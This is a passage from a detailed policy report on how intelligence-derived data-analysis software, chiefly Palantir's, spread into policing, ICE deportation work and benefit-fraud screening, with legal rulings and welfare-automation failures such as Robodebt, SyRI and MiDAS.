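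The national security exclusion is another gap, because the Act does not define national security, and the same software may serve an intelligence agency and a police counter-terrorism unit. Jones and Lanneau (2025), in *Automating Authority*, a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, expect years of litigation over the Act's exemptions. They also object that suppliers can assess their own systems as not high-risk, that much police use will remain secret, and that the EU's large migration and policing databases are exempt until 2030. Police helped to bring about these provisions, and an internal document that Jones and Lanneau obtained credits lobbying by a network of European police officers with "important changes" in national governments' position on the Act.

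### The American exemption

The United States has no equivalent law. In April 2025, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, which replaced one the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. An AI use counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and give the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive particular requirements.

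The memorandum exempts AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems by function. They are systems used for intelligence, for commanding military forces or within weapons, and others that are critical to military or intelligence missions or that hold classified information. Ordinary payroll and personnel software does not count, even at the Pentagon. A targeting program that a benefits agency adapted to look for fraud would lose the exemption, much as it would come under the Act in Europe. A harder case arises when a civilian officer acts on a result from a system that the military or an intelligence agency still controls. The system stays exempt, even though its output may now affect a traveller or an immigrant.

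The president's budget office can also rewrite or withdraw the memorandum without a vote in Congress. The memorandum's largest gap is that it binds only federal agencies, while most American police officers work for cities, counties and states. It would not have applied to Baltimore's police in 2020. A police department in Ohio, where the company is based, could hire the same planes today without being bound by the memorandum or the Fourth Circuit's decision, unless its state or city had passed its own law.

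## Palantir's software in police and immigration work

Palantir, an American company founded in 2003, sells software that searches and combines records its customers already hold. These are mostly arrest reports, visa files, licence-plate readings and other records that officials collected for separate purposes, whereas the Baltimore planes created a new record of people's movements. Intelligence agencies and soldiers used the software before police did, and US deportation officers now carry a version of it on their phones.

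### How link analysis works

Gotham, Palantir's main product for security agencies, performs link analysis, which joins records from many databases to show connections between people, places and events. The software treats each person, car, phone or address as a point and draws a line between two points when a record mentions both.

| Record | What it contains | Connection it adds |
|---|---|---|
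| Arrest report | Police arrested Adam in a blue Ford | Adam to the car |
| Vehicle register | The Ford belongs to Beth | The car to Beth |
| Officer's interview card | Beth was in a park with Carl | Beth to Carl |
| Housing file | Carl lives at the same address as Dana | Carl to Dana |

A detective who searches for one person can now find another who has never met that person and may have no police record. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studied the Los Angeles police, calls people tracked only because of their connections a "secondary surveillance network", according to *Nightmarish Implements*, a review of her book in The New Rambler Review.

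Such networks grow quickly. If every person connects to ten new people, Adam leads to 10 people in one step, 100 in two and 1,000 in three. Errors also accumulate, because the software must match the Ford in two records, then Beth's name, then Carl's, to get from Adam to Dana. If each match is 90 per cent likely to be right and the errors are independent, all three are right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even a correct chain is not evidence that Dana did anything wrong.

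### From the CIA's investment fund to police departments

Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel had also co-founded the payment company PayPal, and thought that its methods for spotting fraud could help find terrorists. In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that the CIA had set up, invested about $2 million in Palantir in the mid-2000s. Thiel invested far more, but the fund's backing gave Palantir's engineers access to intelligence analysts, who tried early versions of the software and asked for changes.

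Files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, document Palantir's intelligence work. The Intercept (2025) describes how analysts could move data from XKEYSCORE, the NSA's system for searching intercepted internet traffic, straight into Palantir's software. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, noted that Palantir had developed its tools with intelligence analysts. By about 2010, American marines and special forces in Afghanistan were using the software to map the networks behind roadside bombs.

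The US Army resisted for longer because it was building its own system. Palantir sued in 2016, arguing that the Army had to consider commercial products first, and won. The Army is now a very large customer. In 2025 it announced an agreement that allows it and other defence agencies to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over a period of up to ten years, though it does not commit them to spending that much.

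The Los Angeles police began using Palantir in 2009, after the intelligence agencies but well before the Army's large contracts. The transfer has the top grade on the evidence scale, "same product under contract", but it doesn't show that link analysis began in the military. American police were drawing charts of criminal networks by hand in the 1970s, and other companies sold them software for it before Palantir existed. The software that came from intelligence work let police do this faster and more broadly.

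### Operation LASER's list of people

Brayne interviewed and observed Los Angeles officers as they adopted these tools, and found that their use was much less uniform than the department's reputation suggested. CNN (2017) reported that some divisions did not use Palantir and some staff had never heard of it. One civilian employee described the department's approach as collecting ever more data in the hope that "something good will just happen". Officers who did use the software could search many databases at once and request an automatic alert when a new record about a person or car appeared.

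Operation LASER (Los Angeles' Strategic Extraction and Restoration) used Palantir's software to help decide whom officers should watch. The federally funded programme began in 2011 in one high-crime part of the city, and its designers compared it to a surgeon's laser removing a tumour. Analysts gave each candidate a risk score. Life & Letters (2020), a University of Texas magazine, reports from Brayne's research that a person received five points each for known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, a history of violent crime, and being on parole or probation. Every recorded contact with the police added one point.

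Suppose two men are on probation and each has a handgun arrest, so each has ten points. Officers stop one of them six times and find nothing, but he now has 16 points and ranks well above the other. His higher rank gives officers a reason to stop him again. Stops alone could drive this feedback loop, whereas PredPol's depended on crimes that officers found.

The people with the highest scores were listed in "chronic offender" bulletins. These were officially for information only, and the people in them were not wanted for any particular crime. Officers decided whether to look for them, question them or leave them alone.

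The police commission held a special meeting on the Los Angeles Police Department's data-driven methods in July 2018. In August the department suspended its chronic offender bulletins, in which each of the city's 21 police areas listed its top 12 people. The Los Angeles Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, published in March 2019, found that 44 per cent of those labelled chronic offenders had no more than one arrest for a violent crime. Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time* summarises the review's findings on the bulletins.

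The ranking rule may explain part of that figure. Twelve names from each of 21 areas make 252 people, however many dangerous people there are, so a quiet area would have to fill its list with less serious cases. A fixed minimum score would have avoided this, but police contacts would still have inflated the scores.

CNN (2019) reported that a community backlash had prompted the review and that the auditors recommended more transparency, consistency and oversight. The department went further that April and ended the lists, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. Public pressure had ended the scoring of people, but the department kept the less visible Palantir search software that had supported it.

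### The undisclosed project in New Orleans

New Orleans used Palantir's software for six years before most of its politicians knew. In 2012 the company offered it to the city for free, as part of Mayor Mitch Landrieu's campaign to reduce murders. Because the city paid nothing, the project did not go through the usual purchasing process or come before the city council. Private donations allowed a project in Baltimore to bypass the same steps in 2016.

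Analysts used police records, social media and other data to link people to gangs and earlier shootings, and to identify those most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The police invited some people with gang connections to meetings where officials offered help with work and training, and warned them of prosecution if the violence continued. Prosecutors also used network analysis to build cases against gangs. People who were offered help or charged had no way to know that the software had contributed.

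The technology site The Verge revealed the arrangement in February 2018. Council members and defence lawyers said they had not known about it, and the city let the agreement lapse within weeks. Murders had fallen in the project's first years and later risen, but no independent evaluation separated the software's effect from that of the wider campaign. The city dropped the software because of how it had acquired it, so the episode is poor evidence on whether residents would have accepted it after an open debate.

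### Germany's constitutional court sets conditions

Police in the German state of Hesse have used hessenDATA, an adapted version of Gotham, since 2017. A civil rights organisation challenged the state law that authorised it, along with a similar law in Hamburg, where the police had not yet begun using such a system. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found both laws unconstitutional.

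The court started from people's right to control how their personal data is used. It accepted that the police had lawfully collected the records, but held that analysing them together can be a further intrusion, because it can produce knowledge that no single record contains. The two laws set almost no limits on the data or methods police could use. With a click, police could build profiles of people and their circles. They could also end up investigating witnesses or bystanders whose names were in the files, like Dana in the example above.

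The judges allowed automated analysis but required legislators to match the conditions for it to the seriousness of the intrusion. Police may combine large amounts of varied data with few restrictions on method only if there is a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. For a lesser danger, the law must narrow the data, the search methods or both. The Fourth Circuit reasoned similarly about Baltimore, but the German ruling also covers the combination of ordinary police files.

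The ruling voided Hamburg's provision immediately. Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, and it amended the law that summer and kept the software. North Rhine-Westphalia was already using a Palantir system, Bavaria put one into operation in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg passed a law to permit one in 2025. The same civil rights organisation has brought new complaints, arguing that the revised laws are still too broad. The ruling strengthened people's legal protection, but it also gave other states a guide to drafting laws that let their police use the software.

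### From case files to ImmigrationOS

Palantir says it has worked with ICE since President Obama's first term. Its early users there investigated smuggling and other cross-border crime with a search system called Falcon. In 2014 ICE awarded the company a contract worth about $41 million for Investigative Case Management, a system for managing cases from the first lead to prosecution or deportation. The ACLU notes that, according to the Department of Homeland Security's own privacy assessment, users can also "perform investigative research" with it.

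Palantir long emphasised that it worked for ICE's criminal investigators and not for its deportation branch, but that distinction had begun to break down by 2017. Documents published in 2019 by Mijente, a Latino campaign group, showed that agents had used the company's case system in an operation against relatives who took in unaccompanied migrant children.

In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir nearly $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations* reported. The contract runs into 2027. The system was to help choose and prioritise people for deportation, track those who left the country without being deported, and manage the steps between selection and departure. ICE did not invite competing bids, arguing that the need was urgent and that only Palantir could deliver in time. 404 Media obtained Palantir's internal explanation,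 which describes a three-week sprint to build prototypes at an ICE laboratory, after which ICE and Palantir expanded the contract.

Work for the deportation branch thus went from a marginal part of Palantir's work to a central one. The case system's use widened gradually, through function creep, but ICE bought ImmigrationOS openly and published its reasons. Less is known about the results. ICE and Palantir would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) whether the system had helped to compile the government's "Worst of the Worst" lists of immigrants.

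### ELITE's map and address score

404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed in January 2026 that Palantir was working on a tool for ICE. ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, puts possible deportation targets on a map. According to Biometric Update, an officer can select one person or draw a boundary around a neighbourhood to see many people at once, then filter them by criminal history, location and other categories. Each person's dossier gives an address and a "confidence score" for it. The leaked manual described in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* lists the federal health department among the sources of these addresses.

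The score estimates whether a person currently lives at an address. It does not show whether the person is dangerous, whether the government may legally deport them, or who else may answer the door. Nobody outside the government has published a test of its accuracy.

*Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026) quotes an ICE official's sworn testimony in Oregon about how officers use the map. The official said that officers would not go to a house with one pin and a likelihood of "like 10 percent", and would prefer "a more dense population". Suppose one street has ten pins with scores of 90 per cent, and another has forty pins with scores of 30 per cent. If the scores are accurate, officers should expect nine correct addresses on the first street and twelve on the second. Officers who want the most arrests would choose the second street, but 28 of its 40 addresses would be wrong, so they would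 meet many more people they were not looking for.

ICE officers decide where to go, whom to stop and whom to arrest, so there is a human in the loop. The software has the most influence on where they go. Officers choose a neighbourhood from its map, and once there they may question people who had no pin on the map.

*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security classifies ELITE as a tool that produces "normalized address data", meaning addresses put into a standard form. Under that classification, ELITE is not a principal basis for decisions about people's rights, so the White House memorandum's safeguards do not apply. The officer's testimony makes this classification hard to defend. A map that determines which neighbourhood officers visit is at least an important basis for the arrests that follow, though the department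 could argue that an officer makes a separate legal judgement about each person.

### How Medicaid records reached ICE

The health department's data include records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. More than 20 states sued to keep these records from immigration officers. In December 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, allowed the government to share basic details, such as home addresses and dates of birth, about immigrants from those states who lacked legal status. He did not allow it to share data on citizens or on immigrants in the country lawfully.

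The government broke those limits within weeks. According to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), Medicaid officials on 7 January sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, including lawful residents. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. In July the government admitted that Medicaid officials had accidentally sent the large file again. ICE said it deleted that copy without using it for enforcement, but a wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had the January version.

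Court filings that month showed that ICE had also passed improperly shared data to Palantir. When the states asked how officials had made sure that contractors deleted it, the government answered that staff had sent the data through a Microsoft Teams chat and then removed it from the chat. Palantir says it deleted the data on the government's instructions. The filings show that ICE could not say with confidence where its copies were, but they do not establish that officers used this file in ELITE to find anyone.

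Chhabria has also found it hard to define whose records ICE may use. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reported that he told the states and the government to agree on the scope of his order because he was unsure how it applied to people who were brought to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation.

ICE has also sought data from other sources. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* that the agency planned to pay the data broker millions of dollars for records to load into a Palantir platform. In October, Knutson (2026) reported in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* that Palantir was preparing to load voter data into a tool it had built for ICE. Each new source may correct some old addresses, but it also gives people a reason to avoid the service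 that first collected their data. For example, a patient who fears deportation may decide not to enrol in Medicaid.

### New officers and a missing privacy assessment

ELITE became available on officers' phones during the enforcement surge in Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26, while ICE was adding more than 12,000 employees. For *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) spoke to five ICE officials from different regions, who said that the app was standard on every deportation officer's phone and that officers without completed background checks were still working in their areas. One recent recruit said new officers could open it "without full background clearance". These accounts are good evidence of a widespread problem, but they do not show that every new hire used ELITE before being vetted.

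A 2002 law requires federal agencies to assess the privacy risks of new systems that handle personal information, and normally to publish the result. The department has published no assessment of ELITE. Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026) reports that Mary Ellen Callahan, the department's former chief privacy officer, told The Intercept that its privacy office had published one assessment in the past year, compared with 228 during her three and a half years in charge. Yearly variation in the number of new systems can hardly explain so large a fall. Without an assessment, people cannot easily find out which records ELITE draws on or how to correct a wrong address.

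Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues raise another legal question, about federal rules on computer matching. In some cases, these rules require agencies that compare each other's records to sign a formal agreement, tell the people concerned and let them check the information before acting against them. There is no public sign that ICE did any of this for ELITE, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues acknowledge that too little is known about the system to say whether the rules cover it.

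### Who owns the data and who makes the decisions

Palantir defends its work by saying that customers own their data and make the decisions. In a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) described its role in ELITE as "data integration". It said ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. It denied building a "master database" of the population. It also wrote that each customer's system is separate, that any sharing between departments must follow the law, and that its software keeps a permanent log of what users do.

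The claim about ownership mostly holds up. Nothing in the public record shows Palantir selling ICE's data or using it for its own purposes, and EFF says it never accused the company of building a single central database. EFF objects that officers can search many databases through one screen, which gives them much the same power. Owning data can also be less useful without the analysis built from it. New York's police had their original records when they ended their Palantir contract in 2017, but they also wanted the connections they had built from them. BuzzFeed News reported a dispute over whether the company had handed back this analysis in a form that other software could read.

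Palantir's account of how officers use ELITE is much weaker. The Oregon testimony describes officers choosing areas by the density of pins. According to EFF, the manual also tells users running "Special Operations" to turn off filters and display every target in a dataset. Those operations may begin with a list of named people, as Palantir says, but the tool also supports choosing places.

Permanent logs could help expose misuse if somebody reads them and can act on what they find. ICE's record is not reassuring. According to an internal email from 2020, reported by Biometric Update, Falcon did not automatically close accounts when users left the government or their background checks expired, although other ICE systems did. Since ICE manages access, this supports Palantir's view that the customer is in charge, but it also shows why customer control offers limited protection.

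Critics, including the American Immigration Council in *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System*, argue that a supplier shares responsibility because its design affects what officials do. The map of pins is a good example. A tool that showed one address at a time, and only for people with deportation orders, would make neighbourhood sweeps harder to plan. Palantir also says it regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values. If it chooses projects on moral grounds, it cannot consistently treat their consequences as entirely the customer's responsibility.

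Critics sometimes overstate Palantir's role. EFF cites reporting that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people with neither a criminal history nor a deportation order. This is serious evidence about ICE, but it does not show that ELITE selected those people, and officers could have made many of the arrests without it. Some critics had also blamed Palantir for helping Customs and Border Protection, but EFF accepts the company's statement that it has no contract with the agency.

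Palantir also assumes that its customers are free to go elsewhere. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security signed a five-year agreement that lets its agencies buy up to $1 billion of Palantir's software and services. SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the agencies buy through individual orders, so they may never spend the full sum. The department did not seek competing bids, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS OCIO inks $1 Billion BPA with Palantir*. Tang's *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (2026) reports that in October ICE cancelled a competition of that value for a system that tracks visa screening and moved the work to Palantir's Foundry platform. Problems that a 2022 audit had found in the records were still unresolved.

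ICE can reasonably argue that a supplier who knows its systems will work faster and that separate products may not connect. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues warn that dependence on Palantir can become the justification for giving it more contracts. This would help the software spread even if officials and the public had become no more willing to accept automated decisions. Palantir also has contracts with benefit and tax authorities.

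In November 2026, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said he agreed with President Trump that the deportation campaign had gone too far. According to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026), Karp welcomed the president's public admission and said he had already been making the same point privately.

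## Intelligence software and the search for benefit fraud

The US government began using Palantir's software to search for fraud in public spending in 2009, the year the Los Angeles police also began using it. The customer was the Recovery Accountability and Transparency Board, which Congress created that February to oversee a $787 billion stimulus programme. Twelve inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, sat on the Board under a full-time chairman, Earl Devaney. In October the Board opened an operations centre, where analysts investigated companies and organisations receiving stimulus money.

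The analysts combined lists of banned contractors, Treasury records on financial crime and other law enforcement files with lawsuits and newspaper articles, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Turn To More Comprehensive Tools To Find Health Care Fraud*. They then used link analysis to connect people and companies.

### The case made to the Senate

Devaney told a Senate subcommittee in August 2010 that some of the software had already been used "in the terrorism setting", according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Transforming Government Through Innovative Tools and Technologies* (2011). He added that banks and credit card companies had used similar tools. The Board's paper *Accountability and Transparency* makes the same comparison and says that, within the federal government, only counter-terrorism and law enforcement officials had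 used such tools before.

Palantir's Alex Karp argued that terrorists and professional fraudsters are both hard to find because no single database reveals them. The members of a plot may each appear in a different database, while a known fraudster changes name, company and address, and relies on associates to hide the change. Karp also said that PayPal's method, the model for Palantir's product, had cut fraud at PayPal by 90 per cent or more.

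The Board's purchase has the top grade on the evidence scale, "same product under contract". But the idea behind the product started in fraud detection, so the purchase returned it to its original use. Karp's comparison works much better for organised crime than for ordinary benefit errors, because a claimant who misreports a week's wages has no hidden network for the software to find.

The White House had already announced in June 2010 that it would extend the experiment with a pilot in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and in Medicaid. Route Fifty's *No pulse, no pay* (2010) reported that if the pilot worked, the government would invite competing bids for that tool or a similar one. Daniel Werfel, the controller at the White House budget office, told the senators that the main targets were medical providers. Some had billed for treatments that never took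 place, and others had been banned and had come back under new names.

Werfel pointed to $110 billion in improper federal payments in 2009, including $65 billion from Medicare and Medicaid. One senator called the $65 billion "fraud", but an improper payment is any payment that officials should not have made or that was for the wrong amount, including underpayments and payments with missing paperwork. Link analysis cannot fix most of these, so the total made the case for the software look stronger than it was.

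Senator John McCain asked what the Board had achieved. Devaney said that more than 350 criminal investigations were open, but no significant one had finished. The only guilty pleas he could mention came from people who had wrongly received $250 Social Security cheques. The subcommittee's chairman then prompted him to describe awards that agencies had cancelled after warnings from the Board, including contracts worth more than $7 million with a banned company. That was a useful result, but Werfel had noted that the list of banned companies was on a public website, so a routine check would have been enough to identify the company.

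### What the analysts found

A later case better shows what link analysis could add. GAO's *Federal Spending Accountability* (2015) describes a company that had received a $6.4 million stimulus award despite owing money to the government. The Board's analysts found a news article identifying it as a joint venture between an individual and a second company. Four of the second company's employees had been indicted for fraud in 2006. The individual was the registered agent of 42 companies, 15 of them at a home address in Florida. The other 27 had the same address as the award recipient, at a vacant lot in Gary, Indiana.

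In *Testimony of the Honorable Calvin L. Scovel III* (2011), Scovel told the Senate that analysts in the Medicare pilot had also uncovered a possible fraud scheme and identified more providers for investigation. Several newly enrolled providers involved people the government had banned. When a prosecutor asked about six people charged with Medicare fraud, the analysts connected them to 120 medical businesses, about a quarter of which the prosecutor had not known about. Scovel, the Board's vice-chairman, chose successful examples and did not say how many of the connections turned out to be innocent.

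Supporters claimed much more for the Board as a whole. Devaney said that big government programmes usually lose 5 to 7 per cent to fraud and that the Board had kept losses below 1 per cent. In *Fighting fraud, waste, and abuse*, Fine repeats the figure, calls the Board's work outstanding and discloses that he was a member. On $787 billion, the difference between 5 per cent and 1 per cent is about $31 billion. By comparison, Congress gave the Board a little over $175 million in almost seven years, according to *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*.

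The claim is hard to test because nobody can count fraud that investigators missed. The Board's paper cites the small share of awards under investigation, less than half of one per cent, as a good sign, but weak detection would also keep that share small. Even if fraud was unusually low, the software may have had little to do with it. The stimulus law also required recipients to report their spending on a public website, and the inspectors general trained thousands of officials and recipients to prevent fraud.

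### Closure and revival

The operations centre's work expanded beyond stimulus spending. More than 50 federal agencies and inspectors general asked for its help, and in two years it researched about 1.7 million people and organisations connected with $36.4 billion in federal money. Congress allowed the Treasury to take over the centre when the Board's term ended in 2015, but the Treasury declined. The equipment was ageing, the Treasury could not simply transfer the staff, and it would have had to reopen the software contracts to competition. It also lacked the Board's law enforcement powers. The inspectors general's council estimated that the centre would cost about $10 million a year to run, which the council could not afford.

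The centre closed that September, and by March 2019 GAO thought there was little left to preserve. Intelligence software had been used in this role for about six years. Its use ended because of money, contracts and legal powers, and public opposition played no visible part.

The method came back into use during the pandemic. Congress set up the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) in 2020 to oversee what became $5 trillion in relief, and PRAC's *Using Data Intelligence to Fight Pandemic Fraud* describes link analysis, searches for unusual patterns and risk models. By January 2026 the committee had built a "fraud prevention engine" from more than 5 million relief applications. The engine can review 20,000 applications a second and flag suspicious ones before payment, according to Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026). The committee's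 director told Congress that the engine would have flagged at least "tens of billions of dollars" in fraudulent claims if it had existed when the pandemic began.

That estimate leaves out the honest applicants whom the engine would have flagged. Suppose a million people apply and 5 per cent of the applications are fraudulent. An engine that catches 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest applications will flag 45,000 fraudulent ones and 47,500 honest ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on how flagged applications are handled. A quick check by an official may do little harm, but a long delay in payment could ruin a small business.

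### Scores from the credit industry

In May 2011 the Recovery Board was also developing a risk score, but had not yet tested whether it worked. Scovel called it a "fraud-risk scorecard" and compared it to the credit scores that lenders use. Analysts using link analysis usually start with a suspect, whereas a scorecard helps them choose where to look by ranking every transaction.

The Board bought the scorecard's mathematical models for $187,000 from Counter Terrorism Operations Center, LLC, according to contract records in ProPublica's *Recovery Tracker*. Unlike the Board's link analysis software, the scorecard has no documented history in intelligence work. The seller's name suggests a background in security, but it doesn't show that anyone had used the models against terrorists. The best evidence on the scoring method is Scovel's comparison with credit scoring.

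Medicare's national scoring system also has a mixed history, since a defence company supplied it but the method came from consumer finance. In June 2011 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, held a competition and chose Northrop Grumman, a large weapons manufacturer, to supply it. CMS's *New Technology to Help Fight Medicare Fraud* (2011) compares the technology to that of credit card companies. The system gives claims risk scores before Medicare pays them and sends alerts to staff, who decide which to investigate.

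CMS's *Fraud Prevention System* credits the system with identifying or preventing $210.7 million in improper payments in its second year, or $5 for every $1 spent. The total includes investigations that the system only supported or sped up, so staff might have found some of the money without it. It is less than half of one per cent of the $47 billion that Medicare paid improperly in 2009. GAO's *Medicare Fraud Prevention* (2012) had already urged the agency to define how it would measure the system's effectiveness.

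### Tax, small business and food-benefit contracts

Palantir's largest known anti-fraud contract of this kind is with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose criminal investigators have used its software since 2018. The IRS has paid more than $130 million for the platform, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining*. The platform includes Gotham, which police also use, and searches tax returns, bank statements, health insurance data and financial crime records. Investigators can also use it to map a suspect's calls, texts and emails.

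This use resembles the Recovery Board's, since the stated targets are money laundering and organised tax fraud. American Oversight, the watchdog that obtained the contract papers, worries that officials could turn the platform against other people. The Intercept cites reports that the investigators have shifted their attention to left-leaning groups and that the IRS has worked on supplying data for deportations. Those reports make the concern reasonable but do not show that anyone used Palantir's platform for either purpose.

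The Small Business Administration signed a $300,000 pilot contract with Palantir in January 2026, FedScoop reported. In July the agency announced that it was expanding the work, which uses Palantir's software to flag anomalies and signs of coordinated fraud in pandemic loans. By then it had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers in five states and had referred over 560,000 suspected fraudulent borrowers, with $22 billion in loans, to the Treasury for collection. The referred borrowers had an average of about $39,000 in loans, so many were probably very small businesses.

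The announcement does not say that Palantir's software selected these borrowers. If the software does select borrowers in future, a tool designed to help investigators will affect many more people. Suspended borrowers cannot get new small business or disaster loans, even though the agency describes the fraud only as suspected.

The Department of Agriculture has gone furthest in treating benefit fraud as a security problem. In 2025 its National Farm Security Action Plan made preventing food-benefit fraud a national security priority. The department then signed a purchasing agreement with Palantir, worth up to $300 million, to help carry out the plan. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, identified two food-benefit contracts under this agreement. A $250,000 pilot ran from April to June 2026, and a $27.9 million platform called Starlight is due to run until June 2027.

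The department has disclosed very little about how Starlight identifies suspected fraud. It might look for shops that illegally exchange benefits for cash, or for households that misstate their income. The difference matters because a wrong accusation could leave a family without money for food, and about 42 million people used the benefits in 2025. The department has also demanded personal data on recipients from the states; twenty-nine complied, and the Justice Department is suing states that refused. EPIC suspects that these demands are connected to the Palantir contracts but has not established that they are.

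The description of fraud as a national security matter is evidence of how officials justified the spending, but it does not make Starlight a military tool. The label may still have practical effects, since the department awarded the wider agreement without competition and described the work as including the "detection of threats or anomalies".

### Welfare systems that grew out of data matching

The Recovery Board's work does little to explain how governments came to check and score benefit claimants. American welfare officials were already comparing benefit lists with the federal payroll by computer in 1977, under Project Match. Congress regulated such comparisons in 1988, and Scovel later asked it in testimony to exempt the Board and the inspectors general from those rules. Three of the best-known failures in automated welfare grew out of this kind of auditing.

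Australia had compared tax and benefit records since the early 1990s. Staff used to investigate the differences, checking with employers where necessary. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in 2015 and expanded the next year, the welfare agency automated much of this work and told claimants to explain the differences themselves. If they did not, it often calculated a debt by spreading their annual income evenly over the year.

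Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months, loses the job, then claims benefits for the next six months and correctly reports no wages. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so the claimant appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The error comes from assuming steady earnings, which many people who need benefits don't have.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful. A judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

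Scott Morrison connects Robodebt with border security. He became social services minister in December 2014 after running Australia's military-led operation against migrant boats, and promised to be a tough "welfare cop". His career may help to explain the government's enthusiasm for enforcement, but not the scheme's method, because officials in the welfare agency devised the scheme from their existing data matching.

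The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) also came from welfare and tax enforcement. Dutch agencies had worked in joint anti-fraud teams since 2003, and one earlier project compared benefit records with household water use to find people who falsely claimed to live alone. A law that took effect in 2014 let agencies combine many more kinds of data, including records of work, taxes, debts and housing. The Inlichtingenbureau, a data-matching service for local welfare offices, replaced names with codes and ran the data through a secret risk model. It sent the flagged cases to government analysts, who decided which to report for investigation. "Inlichtingen" can mean "intelligence", but the bureau had nothing to do with spying.

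A court in The Hague struck down SyRI's legal basis in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life. The judges accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim, but the government would not disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. They also saw a risk of discrimination, since agencies had used SyRI only in poorer "problem" districts. The secrecy around the risk model makes it impossible to give a reliable error rate.

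Michigan's MiDAS system, which the state's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013, came out of tax administration and commercial data analysis. Its main supplier, FAST Enterprises, was best known for tax software, and the analytics company SAS supplied fraud detection tools. MiDAS looked for differences between claimants' and employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly income evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If nobody replied in time, the system could determine that the claimant had committed fraud and impose a penalty of four times the disputed amount.

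Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first two years. About 85 per cent of some 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the roughly 22,600 findings in which staff had taken some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much human review helped, but staff involvement was far from enough to prevent wrong findings. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

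### Possible security links in Britain and India

Britain's tax authority has used a system called Connect since about 2010. It joins tax returns with bank, property and other records to find people who may owe more tax. Detica, a consultancy that had long worked for British intelligence agencies, helped to build it. The arms company BAE Systems had bought Detica in 2008.

Detica's staff may have brought useful experience from intelligence work, which would support the grade "same researchers or funding". But Detica had also sold network analysis software to insurers and banks to find fraud rings, so the tax authority could have bought much the same thing without any intelligence connection. Connect is also mainly a tool for choosing tax investigations, which makes it closer to the IRS platform than to a system that decides whether someone receives benefits.

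Around 2016, the Indian state of Telangana began using Samagra Vedika, a system that joins records from many departments to build a profile of each resident. Officials have used it to find people whose cars, property or jobs appear to disqualify them from subsidised food. At about the same time, Telangana's police were developing a similar collection of profiles, the Integrated People Information Hub. The overlap deserves investigation, but similar aims and dates don't prove a connection. Samagra Vedika's matching software came from Posidex, a local company that also sold it to banks to recognise the same customer in different records. Even a proven link to the hub would show a transfer from the police, not from the armed forces.

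Samagra Vedika made errors similar to those of any large matching system. One family lost its subsidised food after the system confused the husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, though not all because of the software. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in person. By that summer officials had reviewed roughly 200,000 cases and found that at least 7.5 per cent of the households had been eligible all along.

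## Israel's counter-terrorism phone tracking in the pandemic

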